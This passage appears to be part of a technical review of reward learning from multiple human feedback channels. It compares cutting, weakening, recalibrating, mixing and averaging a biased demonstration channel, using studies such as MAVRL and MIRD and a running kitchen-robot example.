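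This work supports giving uncertain comparisons less influence, but it can't protect a system from a source like the nervous driver. When a source is wrong by the same amount in every round, its total deviation grows in proportion to K. Shi and colleagues show that no algorithm can then guarantee that the average loss per round falls towards zero. Their theory also covers only sources that provide preferences, so it doesn't address the different likelihoods of preferences and demonstrations.

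### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong give a more basic reason why the data can't identify the faulty channel. They model a person's behaviour as the output of an unknown reward function and an unknown *planner* that turns rewards into actions. They prove that behaviour, even if observed in every possible environment, does not determine which reward function and planner produced it.

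The impatient driver, who turns towards the shelf 70 per cent of the time, illustrates the problem. The following explanations fit his choices at the kitchen door equally well:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| w = 1 | Usually chooses the better action (β_D = 0.21) |
| w = 5 | Usually chooses the worse action (β_D = −0.28) |
| No preference about anything | Turns towards the shelf 70 per cent of the time out of habit |

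Mindermann and Armstrong prove that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out the odd ones. Once the behaviour has been described, adding a trivial planner and reward makes the explanation only slightly more complex. The true explanation has to specify the person's actual values and biases, so it may be no simpler. Some of the simple explanations would lead to very bad results if a robot acted on them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the developer needs *normative assumptions*, such as a view about which actions count as mistakes, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

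Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, simplicity could not separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, yet physicists do separate them. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour also includes what people want, because values explain so many different actions. Defenders answer that simplicity may be enough to predict behaviour but not to recover values, because the shortest accurate description of a person might not contain a planner or a reward.

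This dispute matters less for a robot with a restricted model, because requiring β_D to be at least zero excludes a driver who tends to choose worse actions. But that requirement and the decision to trust preferences over demonstrations are both normative assumptions. Preferences are behaviour too, and a perverse planner could explain them just as well. A developer who cuts the demonstrations assumes that the family's considered answers reflect their values better than someone's driving does. That assumption is often plausible, but a large gap between the channels isn't evidence for it.

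Calibration offers some outside evidence. The developer can tell people what to value, for example that a near miss is exactly as bad as a one-second delay, and then ask them to drive and to compare trips. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards this way, and Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to estimate β. If calibration showed that the nervous driver's bias was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the system could subtract it. The corrected demonstrations and the preferences together would then estimate w with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.20 under the cut. This assumes that people accept the assigned reward and make the same errors when they pursue their own goals.

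### When to cut, weaken or keep the demonstrations

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows before comparing the channels. Pompe and colleagues recommend cutting for users who have some understanding of where their model may be wrong. For reward learning, that leads to the following choices:

| Situation | What to do with the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The driver has a known defect, and calibration can measure it | Keep them and correct the bias |
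| The defect is probably large but hard to model, and the preferences identify the weight well | Cut them for that weight |
| There is no specific defect, but demonstrations far outnumber answers | Weaken them with a bias term |
| There are few answers, and any bias is probably below break-even | Keep them |
| No question has tested the weight | Ask about it before deciding |
| The family judged short clips or could not see important events | Fix the preference model or the questions before cutting |

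If the only known defect is an overestimated β_D, the developer can correct β_D or give it a wider prior instead of cutting. A consistent bias, like the nervous driver's, needs a bias term or a cut.

The right choice can change as data arrive. Even the nervous driver's data are worth keeping while the preferences carry very little information about w, and an η chosen for 40 driving decisions can be far too large for 4,000. A shared bias term adjusts to both changes automatically.

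A developer should also decide separately for each weight whether to cut a channel. For example, if the family can't answer a question about noise, the developer can stop using the demonstrations to estimate the weight on near misses but keep using them for noise, with a wide bias term. This works only if the driver's bias about near misses does not carry over to noise.

Finally, the developer has to consider how much harm a confident error would do. In the running example, suppose the driver is usually unbiased but has a small chance of being wrong by 2. The cut has the lower expected squared error if that chance is above 1.25 per cent, because 0.0125 × 2² = 0.05 = 1/P + 1/D. A smaller chance is enough to favour the cut if large errors do more harm than squared error implies, as they might when a robot carries boiling water past a child. If the robot asks for help when it is unsure, that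 is another reason to use the cut or a mixture, because the full posterior stays narrow when the channels disagree. This assumes that the family could see what they were judging.

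## Reward-learning experiments with a faulty channel

No published experiment has tested a cut in reward learning, but researchers have given reward learners faulty feedback and tried other remedies. The clearest evidence of how one faulty channel affects a joint posterior comes from MAVRL, the neural method that approximates a single posterior for four channels.

### One faulty channel out of four

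Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grid worlds, one with a cliff, one with traps and one with sparse rewards. In each, a simulated person gave 64 preferences, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. The researchers trained a policy on the learned reward and scored its true return on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and near-optimal behaviour gets 100.

They then made one channel at a time much less reliable than MAVRL assumed. The faulty demonstration came from a person with β = 0.1, while the model assumed 10. The faulty preferences had a β of 0.01, and the model assumed 5. The faulty ratings contained random noise that the model ignored. In the test of faulty stops, the person was much slower to intervene than the model expected. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with standard errors where Baur and colleagues report them:

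| Faulty channel | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Preferences | 90 ± 9 | 90 ± 10 | 92 ± 6 |
| Ratings | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Stops | 100 ± 0 | 90 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 |
| Demonstration | 38 ± 13 | 50 ± 17 | 73 ± 9 |
| All four | 43 ± 13 | 50 ± 17 | 54 ± 4 |

MAVRL kept at least 90 per cent of its return when preferences, ratings or stops were faulty. A faulty demonstration cut its return by more than half on the cliff grid and by half on the sparse grid, about as much as faults in all four channels together did.

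A likely reason for this is that 64 nearly random answers mostly contradict each other, while a single demonstration has no others to contradict it. The size of the error in β does not explain it, because MAVRL overestimated β by a factor of 500 for the preferences and only 100 for the demonstration.

In the kitchen door example, suppose w = 5 and the driver has β = 0.1, so he turns towards the shelf 43 per cent of the time. If the system assumes β = 10, its model implies that he almost never makes a mistake. If it considers only w = 1 and w = 5, a single turn towards the shelf multiplies the odds for w = 1 by about 10¹³. The family would have to answer about 20 questions to offset that turn.

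In a summary for general readers, Baur and colleagues write that the shared model automatically determines how much each type of feedback should count. Like any joint posterior, however, it bases this weighting on the noise levels the developer assumes.

### Would dropping the demonstration have helped?

Under a cut, the system would learn the reward only from the preferences, ratings and stops. Baur and colleagues did not test this three-channel combination. They tested each channel alone, every pair and all four together, 11 combinations in total. Their released code fits this count, with 66 tuning studies for the main results, or 11 for each of six environments.

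Smaller sets of sound channels give an indirect answer:

| Feedback used | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with a faulty demonstration | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| Sound preferences alone | 59 | 80 | 78 |
| Sound ratings alone | 41 | 59 | 60 |
| Sound stops alone | 84 | 90 | 46 |
| Sound pairs without the demonstration | 72 to 92 | 71 to 85 | 64 to 90 |

On the cliff and sparse grids, every sound channel alone and every pair of sound channels did better than all four channels with a faulty demonstration, so dropping the demonstration would apparently have been better than keeping it. The trap grid is less clear, because ratings alone, stops alone and one of the pairs scored below 73.

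The pair scores are not very stable. Another version of the paper gives 50 to 73 on the cliff grid and 20 to 65 on the sparse grid. With those figures, every pair still beats the faulty set on the cliff grid, but only one of the three pairs does on the sparse grid.

We also can't infer from the pairs exactly how well all three sound channels would have done together. In a separate experiment, Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback at 64 items and tuned the split between channels. On the cliff grid, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99, while all four channels scored 62. Adding a sound channel can therefore lower the score, at least when it takes data from the others.

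If the three channels had matched the best pair, dropping a sound demonstration would have lowered the score by 8 points on the cliff grid, 15 on the sparse grid and 5 on the trap grid. Dropping a faulty one would have raised it by 54, 35 and 17 points. Dropping the demonstration would therefore raise the expected score if the chance of such a fault were above 13, 30 and 24 per cent respectively. If the three channels had only matched the weakest pair, the thresholds would be 45 per cent on the cliff grid and 59 per cent on the sparse grid, and dropping the demonstration would never raise the expected score on the trap grid.

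### Random noise is not a bias

Ten runs are few for such variable results. A rough 95 per cent interval for the score with a faulty demonstration runs from 8 to 68 on the cliff grid and from 12 to 88 on the sparse grid. The sparse-grid runs seem to have each scored either 100 or 0, since five failures in ten give 50 ± 17 and one failure in ten gives 90 ± 10. If so, five runs failed with the faulty demonstration, one with the faulty preferences and none with sound data. A difference as large as five failures against none would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and one as large as five against one about 14 per cent of the time.

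The amount of data in these runs is also slightly uncertain. According to one appendix, the misspecification tests used the models tuned for 64 items in total. But those models scored only 62, 53 and 46 with sound data, far below the starting scores in the tests, so the larger amounts given above seem more likely.

A bigger limitation is that Baur and colleagues simulated a wrong noise level, not a consistent bias. In the kitchen-door example, mistakes caused by a wrong noise level average out with more data, while those caused by a consistent bias, like the impatient driver's, add up. For the driver with β = 0.1 and a system that assumes β = 10, the chance that his turns favour the wrong value of w is 43 per cent after one turn, 21 per cent after ten and about 0.1 per cent after a hundred, because he still chooses the better turn slightly more often.

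More demonstrations or a better estimate of β_D might therefore have solved the problem in MAVRL's test. With the correct β of 0.1, one turn towards the shelf multiplies the odds for w = 1 by only 1.4. Neither remedy would be enough for the impatient or the nervous driver. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases and leave testing for them to future work.

### Estimating how reliable each channel is

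Ghosal and colleagues addressed the problem of wrong noise levels by measuring the noise separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For each channel, they chose the β that made the feedback most probable under known rewards, then used that β to learn an unknown reward.

The main simulations used 10-by-10 grids of squares in four colours, where the robot had to learn how much the person valued each colour. It received five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards for calibration, and five more on the unknown reward. *Regret* was 0 if the robot did as well as it would have if it had known the true reward, and 1 if it did no better than random behaviour.

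When simulated people were Boltzmann-rational but very unreliable, fitting β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1. The results were close to those of a system that knew the true β. The fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average for each type of feedback.

Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it, as the proofs had suggested, because each mistake in the feedback then counts too heavily against the true reward. Underestimating β barely affected regret but made the estimated reward weights less accurate.

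Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three biases that no β can represent exactly. Short-sighted people discounted later rewards too heavily. People with an "extremal" bias paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two but not with optimism. When a person's demonstrations were both short-sighted and extremal, average regret was:

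| What the system assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| The exact biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

A fitted β can therefore remove much of the damage from some biases. It works best if the value fitted with one reward also suits others, but the best value for optimists varied widely between rewards. The same could happen with the impatient driver. Suppose he always acts as if a near miss mattered only a fifth as much as he has been told. When told that w = 5, he turns towards the shelf 70 per cent of the time and the best non-negative β is 0, so a system calibrated with that reward would ignore him, as a cut does for w. When told that w = 1, he turns towards it 76 per cent of the time and the best β is about 0.29, so calibration would lead the system to trust him.

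A good fit also doesn't guarantee that behaviour is informative about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that Boltzmann models fitted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people very well, but about equally well for every reward, so the behaviour gave almost no evidence about which reward was right. For extreme optimists, every reward fitted about equally badly.

In the running example, fitting the noise level removes little of the nervous driver's bias. Suppose his demonstrations consist of 40 readings of w, each with a variance of 0.4, which gives the total precision of 100. The average squared error measured in calibration would be 0.4 + 0.5² = 0.65. If the system treats all 0.65 as independent noise, the total precision falls to 62, and the posterior mean moves only from 1.40 to 1.36, when the true value is 1.0. The posterior is still too narrow because the system treats the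 bias shared by all 40 readings as 40 independent errors.

### Reliability and the choice of questions

The assumed β also affects which feedback a system asks for. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and let the system choose the type of feedback. When the system assumed β = 1 for all three, it overestimated how much it would learn from demonstrations and underestimated how much it would learn from comparisons. Using the correct values to choose the questions made a large difference. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable channel, but β = 1 was an overestimate for all three. Using the correct values then mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

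Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when both have the same low β. Someone who steers almost at random will mostly take actions that reveal little about the reward, but in a comparison the system can restrict the choice to two trajectories that differ in a useful way. Ghosal and colleagues therefore reject DemPref's fixed rule of starting with demonstrations and then refining the estimate with preferences.

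In a test of the method, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. For each reward, the system fitted β to the feedback on the other four and then tried to recover the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

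The result is encouraging because real people make errors that no one programmed. But the 35 trials come from only seven people and are not independent. Calibration used the same task and interface as the test, so conditions were close to ideal. A family would also have to do extra work to calibrate a household robot.

Fitting β preserves more information than a cut. A noisy but unbiased driver still contributes to the reward estimate, and a nearly random one contributes almost nothing. Fitting β fails when errors have a consistent direction that does not show up as noise. A cut protects w from both these errors and noise.

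### Learning how the demonstrator plans

A more ambitious repair is to learn the bias itself, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Their system used a *differentiable planner*, a planning program that gradient descent can adjust, to learn the person's whole method of planning from data instead of assuming a particular bias such as short-sightedness.

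Learning the planner could recover the reward better than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and switching to one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems need a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming known human biases.

The bias term discussed earlier is one such middle ground. A developer who knows that a driver is nervous needs less data, because they can learn one number instead of an entire planner.

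Learning the planner is also difficult because, as Mindermann and Armstrong identified, behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward. A cut would make them easier to separate, because the preferences would determine w before the system learned how the driver plans. This is an inference from the structure of the cut, and Shah and colleagues did not test a learned planner with a cut.

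### Distrusting both sources

A developer must know which channel is faulty to repair it or cut it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose a method for a developer who doesn't know which one is faulty. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Her statement suggests that she prefers toast and her behavior suggests that she prefers cake, so at least one of these sources is confidently wrong. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

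As we saw in the running example, multiplying the likelihoods can hide such a conflict behind a narrow posterior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the system to become less certain instead. Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), starts with one finished reward function from each source and works as follows:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each has probability b of coming from an agent that pursues the first reward, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the second.
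3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new values of b. The resulting rewards form the distribution.

The method therefore mixes behaviour rather than reward weights. Suppose the preferences suggest w = 5 and the demonstrations suggest w = 1. An agent with w = 5 takes the hall trip, which lasts 16 seconds and has no near misses. An agent with w = 1 takes the fast shelf trip, which lasts 10 seconds and has two near misses. If the simulated set contains equal numbers of each trip, the reward that best explains it has w = 3, because the two trips are equally good at that value.

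### The worst-case guarantee

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in the distribution produces average feature counts (here seconds and near misses) that are a weighted average of the counts from following each of the two sources. The true reward is linear in these features, so the true return also lies between the returns from following the two sources. A robot that follows any reward from the distribution therefore does no worse, on average, than if it followed the worse source.

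If the family's true w is 5, the hall trip has a return of −16 and the fast shelf trip −20. An equal mixture of the two averages −18. MIRD guarantees a return of at least −20, which is also what the robot would get from the faulty demonstrations alone.

The robot gets −16 if the developer cuts the right source and −20 if they cut the wrong one. MIRD gets −18 on average if it favours neither source and the robot follows a reward drawn at random. Cutting therefore has a higher expected return than MIRD when the developer is more likely than not to pick the right source. A developer with some relevant knowledge can also choose how MIRD draws b so that it favours the more trusted source.

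MIRD's main advantage is that the system stays uncertain, so it can ask about the disagreement before doing something irreversible. A robot that has mistakenly discarded one source may be too certain to ask. But MIRD's guarantee is of little use if following the worse source would lead to a disaster. The guarantee also applies only to the environment used in the calculation. A reward that produces good behaviour in one house may produce bad behaviour in another that has routes the simulated agents never had.

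MIRD has other limits as a treatment for biased demonstrations. It starts from two reward functions rather than the channels' posteriors, so it ignores how much data each source had unless the developer adjusts the weights. If both sources share a bias, the resulting reward distribution will have it too.

### Being useful or keeping every possibility open

A distribution that includes more rewards is more likely to include the true one, but it gives the robot less guidance. MIRD favours guidance, so if both sources agree on an aspect of behaviour, every reward in its distribution preserves it.

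A variant called MIRD-IF favours robustness. It assumes that each source may be right about only some of the weights, so it simulates agents with every combination of the sources' weights. Suppose the preferences give the correct weight for near misses but no information about noise, while the demonstrations give the correct weight for noise but the wrong one for near misses. MIRD-IF includes the combination of the two correct weights, which ordinary MIRD can miss.

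The two versions differ from simpler methods as follows:

| Method | Does it preserve behaviour on which the sources agree? | Does it allow each weight to come from either source? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Only if they agree on all behaviour | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Yes, for each feature separately | No |
| MIRD-IF | Only if every combination of weights gives the same behaviour | Yes |

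Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. The robot could turn flour into dough, then bake the dough into cake or use it for avocado toast. It could also make pasta directly from flour. None of these steps could be undone. The robot tried to earn reward while avoiding any action that would greatly reduce its ability to pursue other plausible rewards later.

In one test, the first source valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the second did the reverse, and both valued pasta at 1. The agent using MIRD made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible but used up flour needed for pasta. The agent using MIRD-IF left the flour unused. Its reward posterior allowed for each source being wrong about its favourite dish, in which case pasta would be the best choice.

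The robot should make dough if at least one source is right about which dish to make, but it should save the flour if each source has one wrong weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count the same experiment as a success for MIRD under one standard and for MIRD-IF under the other. The developer still has to make an assumption about the fault, though a weaker one than assuming which channel is faulty.

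In another test, both sources favoured cake. One gave it a weight of 1, and the other gave it a weight of about 0.1, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen that someone had probably made on purpose. The robot baked another cake with every method except the normal distribution, which had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That left a 22 per cent chance that cakes were bad, and this extra uncertainty made the robot too cautious even though the sources agreed.

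When one source rewarded toast and the other gave cake a much smaller reward, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the larger reward. The other methods could favor one source merely because its reward values were larger. But with MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent sometimes did nothing because inverse reinforcement learning had assigned a negative reward to dough.

The researchers ran each test with five random seeds and checked whether the robot behaved as a chosen assumption required. They did not measure how often real feedback satisfies such assumptions. The method needs a complete model of the environment and runs inverse reinforcement learning for every sample, which would be slow in a realistic task.

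### Averaging separate models

Another way to limit one channel's influence is to train a reward model on each channel and average their predictions. Metz and colleagues did this with six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and preferences between such groups. They also tried giving more weight to models that were more certain.

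The average matched the best single type of feedback in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it was no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated. Preliminary experiments suggested that selected combinations of feedback types did better than all six together, which fits the idea that leaving out a channel can help.

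Baur and colleagues also used averaging as a baseline for MAVRL. Averaging scored 94 in one comparison and between 47 and 60 in three others. On the three grids, MAVRL scored between 95 and 100 when all four channels were sound. The researchers object to averaging because separately trained models may use different reward scales, so a developer needs a rule to combine them. A joint posterior avoids this, but it can give a faulty channel most of the weight, whereas a plain average of two models on the same scale gives each half.

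The table compares these methods with the cut on the running example, using the expected squared error in w at three levels of bias. The third column uses the calibrated noise level from earlier, with 40 readings from the driver. The fifth column uses weights equal to one divided by each channel's standard deviation.

| Bias b | Full posterior | Fitted noise level | Plain average | Average weighted by certainty | Cut |
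|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 1.79 | 0.040 |

For the nervous driver, with a bias of 0.5, the plain average has less than half the error of the full posterior. Weighting by certainty makes the average worse, because the biased channel also gives the more certain estimate. The plain average has a lower error than the cut for any bias below about 0.33, so it is a reasonable choice when the developer expects the bias to be small. But its error has no upper limit, because the demonstrations keep half the weight however biased they are. A fitted noise level does better when the bias is very large, because calibration then shows that the driver is unreliable.

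The type of fault matters as much as the method. Metz and colleagues also added noise to each kind of feedback and measured how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones. The match worsened more for ratings and comparisons than for demonstrations, the opposite of the pattern in MAVRL. But Metz and colleagues slightly altered the states and actions recorded in expert demonstrations, while the faulty demonstration in MAVRL came from someone who acted almost at random. Their system also learned only that the demonstrations were better than random behaviour, which can remain true after small alterations, whereas MAVRL treated every step as the choice of a near-perfect planner.
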